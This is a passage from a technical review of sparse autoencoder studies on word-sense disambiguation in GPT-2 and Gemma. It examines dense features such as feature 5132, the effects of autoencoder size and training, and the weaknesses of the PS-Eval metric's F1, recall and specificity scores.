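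Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that sparse autoencoders do not resolve the lexical confound. Their numbers can be read more favourably, since between two thirds and four fifths of the active features are not blind. If no feature distinguished the senses, we would expect most of them to have a *d* below 0.5 with so few sentences, although somewhat fewer would count as blind because a blind feature must also fire for both senses. There is no comparable figure for neurons, so one can't tell whether the autoencoder improved on them.

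A good autoencoder should also contain some blind features. The activations at "bank" include the information that the word is "bank", and an autoencoder has to represent this somehow to reproduce the activations accurately. A feature for the word is only a problem if researchers mistake it for a feature for one of the word's meanings, or if the autoencoder has no separate features for the meanings.

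### Feature 5132

The paper's main example is feature 5132 in the 32,000-feature autoencoder at layer 8. It is sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically generated descriptions of features, labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa reject this description because the feature fires on 47.5% of all inputs, far too many for such a narrow category. They conclude that it encodes lexical form.

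The same 47.5% counts against Ait Hou and Hwa's own conclusion. A feature that detected the word "bank" would be active at "bank" and almost nowhere else. Knowing that feature 5132 is active rules out only about half of all inputs and gives almost no information about which word is present. The feature would fail the specificity test that they use to identify form detectors among neurons, but they don't apply that test to features.

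The count of 232 words is close to what we would expect from a feature unrelated to words. Suppose a feature fired at random on 47.5% of inputs, always with the same strength. With ten sentences per sense, it would qualify as sense-blind for about 53% of the 407 words (217) if "fires for both" means firing in more than 30% of each sense's sentences, and for about 69% (281) if firing less often in one of the senses is enough.

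Feature 5132 could still respond to position, grammar or topic rather than fire at random. It could also be one part of a code in which many features together identify a word, as binary digits together identify a number. In that case, it should fire in nearly all the sentences for some words and almost none for others, which would be easy to check. But being sense-blind for hundreds of words isn't evidence for any of these explanations, because a feature that ignores the word altogether would also get that label.

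Features that fire this often are common and have been studied in their own right. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether dense features are a side effect of training, they took activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions that an autoencoder's dense features represent. A new autoencoder trained on what remained had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the same number of directions belonging to other features, the new autoencoder still learned dense features. Dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the model's activations.

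Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of sparse autoencoder features. Some follow a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or document. Others stay active over long stretches of text and seem to follow the current topic. In the last layers, some make the next token more likely to start with a given letter, and others help regulate how certain the model's predictions are.

The kind of dense feature most relevant here fires mainly at nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Whether a token belongs to one of these classes predicted when many dense features in the early layers would fire, with an AUC of about 0.8. All 407 words in the SemCor set are nouns or verbs, so a feature of this kind would fire at most of them in both senses and appear not to distinguish their senses. In Gemma, though, these features are mostly in the first five layers, whereas feature 5132 is at layer 8 of GPT-2's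 twelve.

Most dense features also come in pairs that point in opposite directions and together represent a single scale. Sun and colleagues found such pairs in GPT-2 small as well. A feature that fires on 47.5% of inputs could easily be half of one. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied, mostly in one model, so their categories may not include whatever feature 5132 responds to. But checking for an opposite partner, and comparing how often the feature fires at different positions and on different parts of speech, would narrow the possibilities.

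Dense features could also distort the overall share of sense-blind features. At layer 8, the smaller autoencoder averages 2.7 blind features per word, or about 1,100 blind labels across the 407 words. Feature 5132 received 232 of them, or 21%. Four or five features like it could account for nearly all the blind labels at that layer. Ait Hou and Hwa say they released the data for each feature, so readers could recompute the shares without the dense features.

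### Autoencoder size and training

Dense features may also explain why quadrupling the number of features made so little difference. If dense features reflect something in the activations themselves, a larger autoencoder should contain them too, and they would again fail to distinguish the senses of most words.

On other tasks, larger autoencoders do seem to help. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how well single units separate categories such as parts of speech, kinds of names and news topics. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the full spread of a unit's activations for each category, so it can detect differences that an average would miss. For parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, the score was 0.34 for the model's own units, 0.54 for an autoencoder with 16,000 features and 0.60 for one with 65,000.

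These categories are much broader than word senses, and the score may favour large autoencoders. Fereidouni and colleagues give the maximum score of 1 to any unit that is active for only one category. A feature that fires just a few times can get this score by chance, and a larger autoencoder probably has more such features. The 30% rule excludes these rare features, which may be one reason the two studies reach different conclusions about autoencoder size.

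Changing how the autoencoder learns may matter more than adding features. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes training with a penalty on features that can be decomposed into others. In an ordinary autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, one feature covered both baked cookies and web cookies. With the penalty, one feature represented the food and two others the web technology. The penalty also separated the "too" in "too hot" from the "too" in "me too", and Adobe's Flash software from a sudden flash. These are selected examples and don't show how often senses are separated overall, but they suggest that an autoencoder need not blend the senses of a word.

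### PS-Eval

Minegishi and colleagues' test, PS-Eval, uses 1,112 pairs of contexts to evaluate an autoencoder without computing effect sizes. It checks whether the same feature has the highest activation at the target word in both contexts of a pair. Ideally, the feature stays the same when the word keeps its meaning and changes when the meaning changes.

*Recall* is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature. *Specificity* is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. *Precision* is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

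Minegishi and colleagues used F1 to compare activation functions, the rules that decide which features stay active. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU also removes values below a small threshold, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest. They ranked ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK third. Half of the pairs have the same meaning, so one can work out accuracy from recall and F1. These results are for layer 4 of GPT-2:

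| Autoencoder | Recall | F1 | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.90 | 0.76 | 72% |
| TopK, *k* = 384 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 67% |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Same top feature for every pair | 1.00 | 0.67 | 50% |

ReLU does best by either measure. But an autoencoder that never distinguished two meanings would also have an F1 of 0.67, and this JumpReLU version does no better than that. F1 ranks it slightly above TopK, although TopK gets far more pairs right. (For what seems to be the same ReLU autoencoder, Minegishi and colleagues report an accuracy of 66% elsewhere, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

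Specificity has the opposite weakness, because an autoencoder whose features fired at random would nearly always have a different top feature in each context. Its specificity would be close to 1 and its accuracy would be 50%. Minegishi and colleagues point this out and recommend looking at several scores together.

This makes their results by layer and component harder to interpret. Specificity rises from about layer 6 of GPT-2, which they take to mean that the model separates meanings gradually. That is plausible, but the ReLU autoencoder's recall also fell, from 0.90 at layer 4 to 0.81 at layer 6. Between those layers, its reported accuracy fell from 66% to 64%, while the accuracy implied by its F1 and recall rose from 72% to 73%. Within layer 4, an autoencoder trained on the attention output had much higher specificity than those trained on the feed-forward output or the running total,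 but a lower F1. Attention brings in the context that distinguishes the senses, but its top feature also changes more often when the meaning stays the same.

At layer 4, accuracy rose from 60% with about 6,000 features to 67% with 49,000, but did not rise further with 98,000 (66%). This is consistent with the small difference between Ait Hou and Hwa's two autoencoders, since both have more than 30,000 features.

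Minegishi and colleagues trained most of these autoencoders on text from the same dataset as the test, which may have helped the autoencoders do better. They also tested three public autoencoders trained by others. The one for GPT-2 small was 66% accurate, with a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.38. The ones for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B were barely better than guessing, at 51% and 52%.

### Why the two tests can disagree

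A specificity of 0.38 means the top feature stayed the same in 62% of the pairs with different meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa also used public GPT-2 autoencoders and found that only 18% to 32% of active features were sense-blind. Both results could be right, because PS-Eval measures a single feature in each context, while the effect-size test measures all the active ones.

Suppose a feature for the word "bank" has an activation of 10 in both senses, a finance feature has 6 in loan sentences and 0 in canoe sentences, and a river feature has 0 in loan sentences and 6 in canoe sentences. The top feature is the same for both senses, so PS-Eval counts this as a failure to distinguish them. The effect-size test shows that the "bank" feature doesn't separate the senses but the finance and river features clearly do. A dense feature with high activations could also be the top feature at nearly every word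 and hide useful features from PS-Eval in the same way.

PS-Eval can also find a difference where the effect sizes are close to zero. If two features both average 5 at "bank" in either sense, small variations between sentences determine which one is highest. The top feature then often changes between a loan sentence and a canoe sentence, but it changes just as often between two loan sentences. Such changes raise specificity and lower recall, so the problem is visible only when both scores are considered together. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning and suggest comparing all the features' activations instead.

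The tests also use different text. PS-Eval repeats the target word after the context, which should make the senses easier to separate than in SemCor. But some of its different-meaning pairs are fairly close, such as saving time and saving old photographs, while Ait Hou and Hwa chose senses that are far apart in WordNet.

Running both tests on one public autoencoder, with the same sentences and without the dense features, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures. The effect size is more useful for finding features to edit or disable, because it gives every feature its own score. PS-Eval is better for checking whether the most prominent feature at a word, often the first one a researcher looks at, reflects the word's meaning in that sentence.
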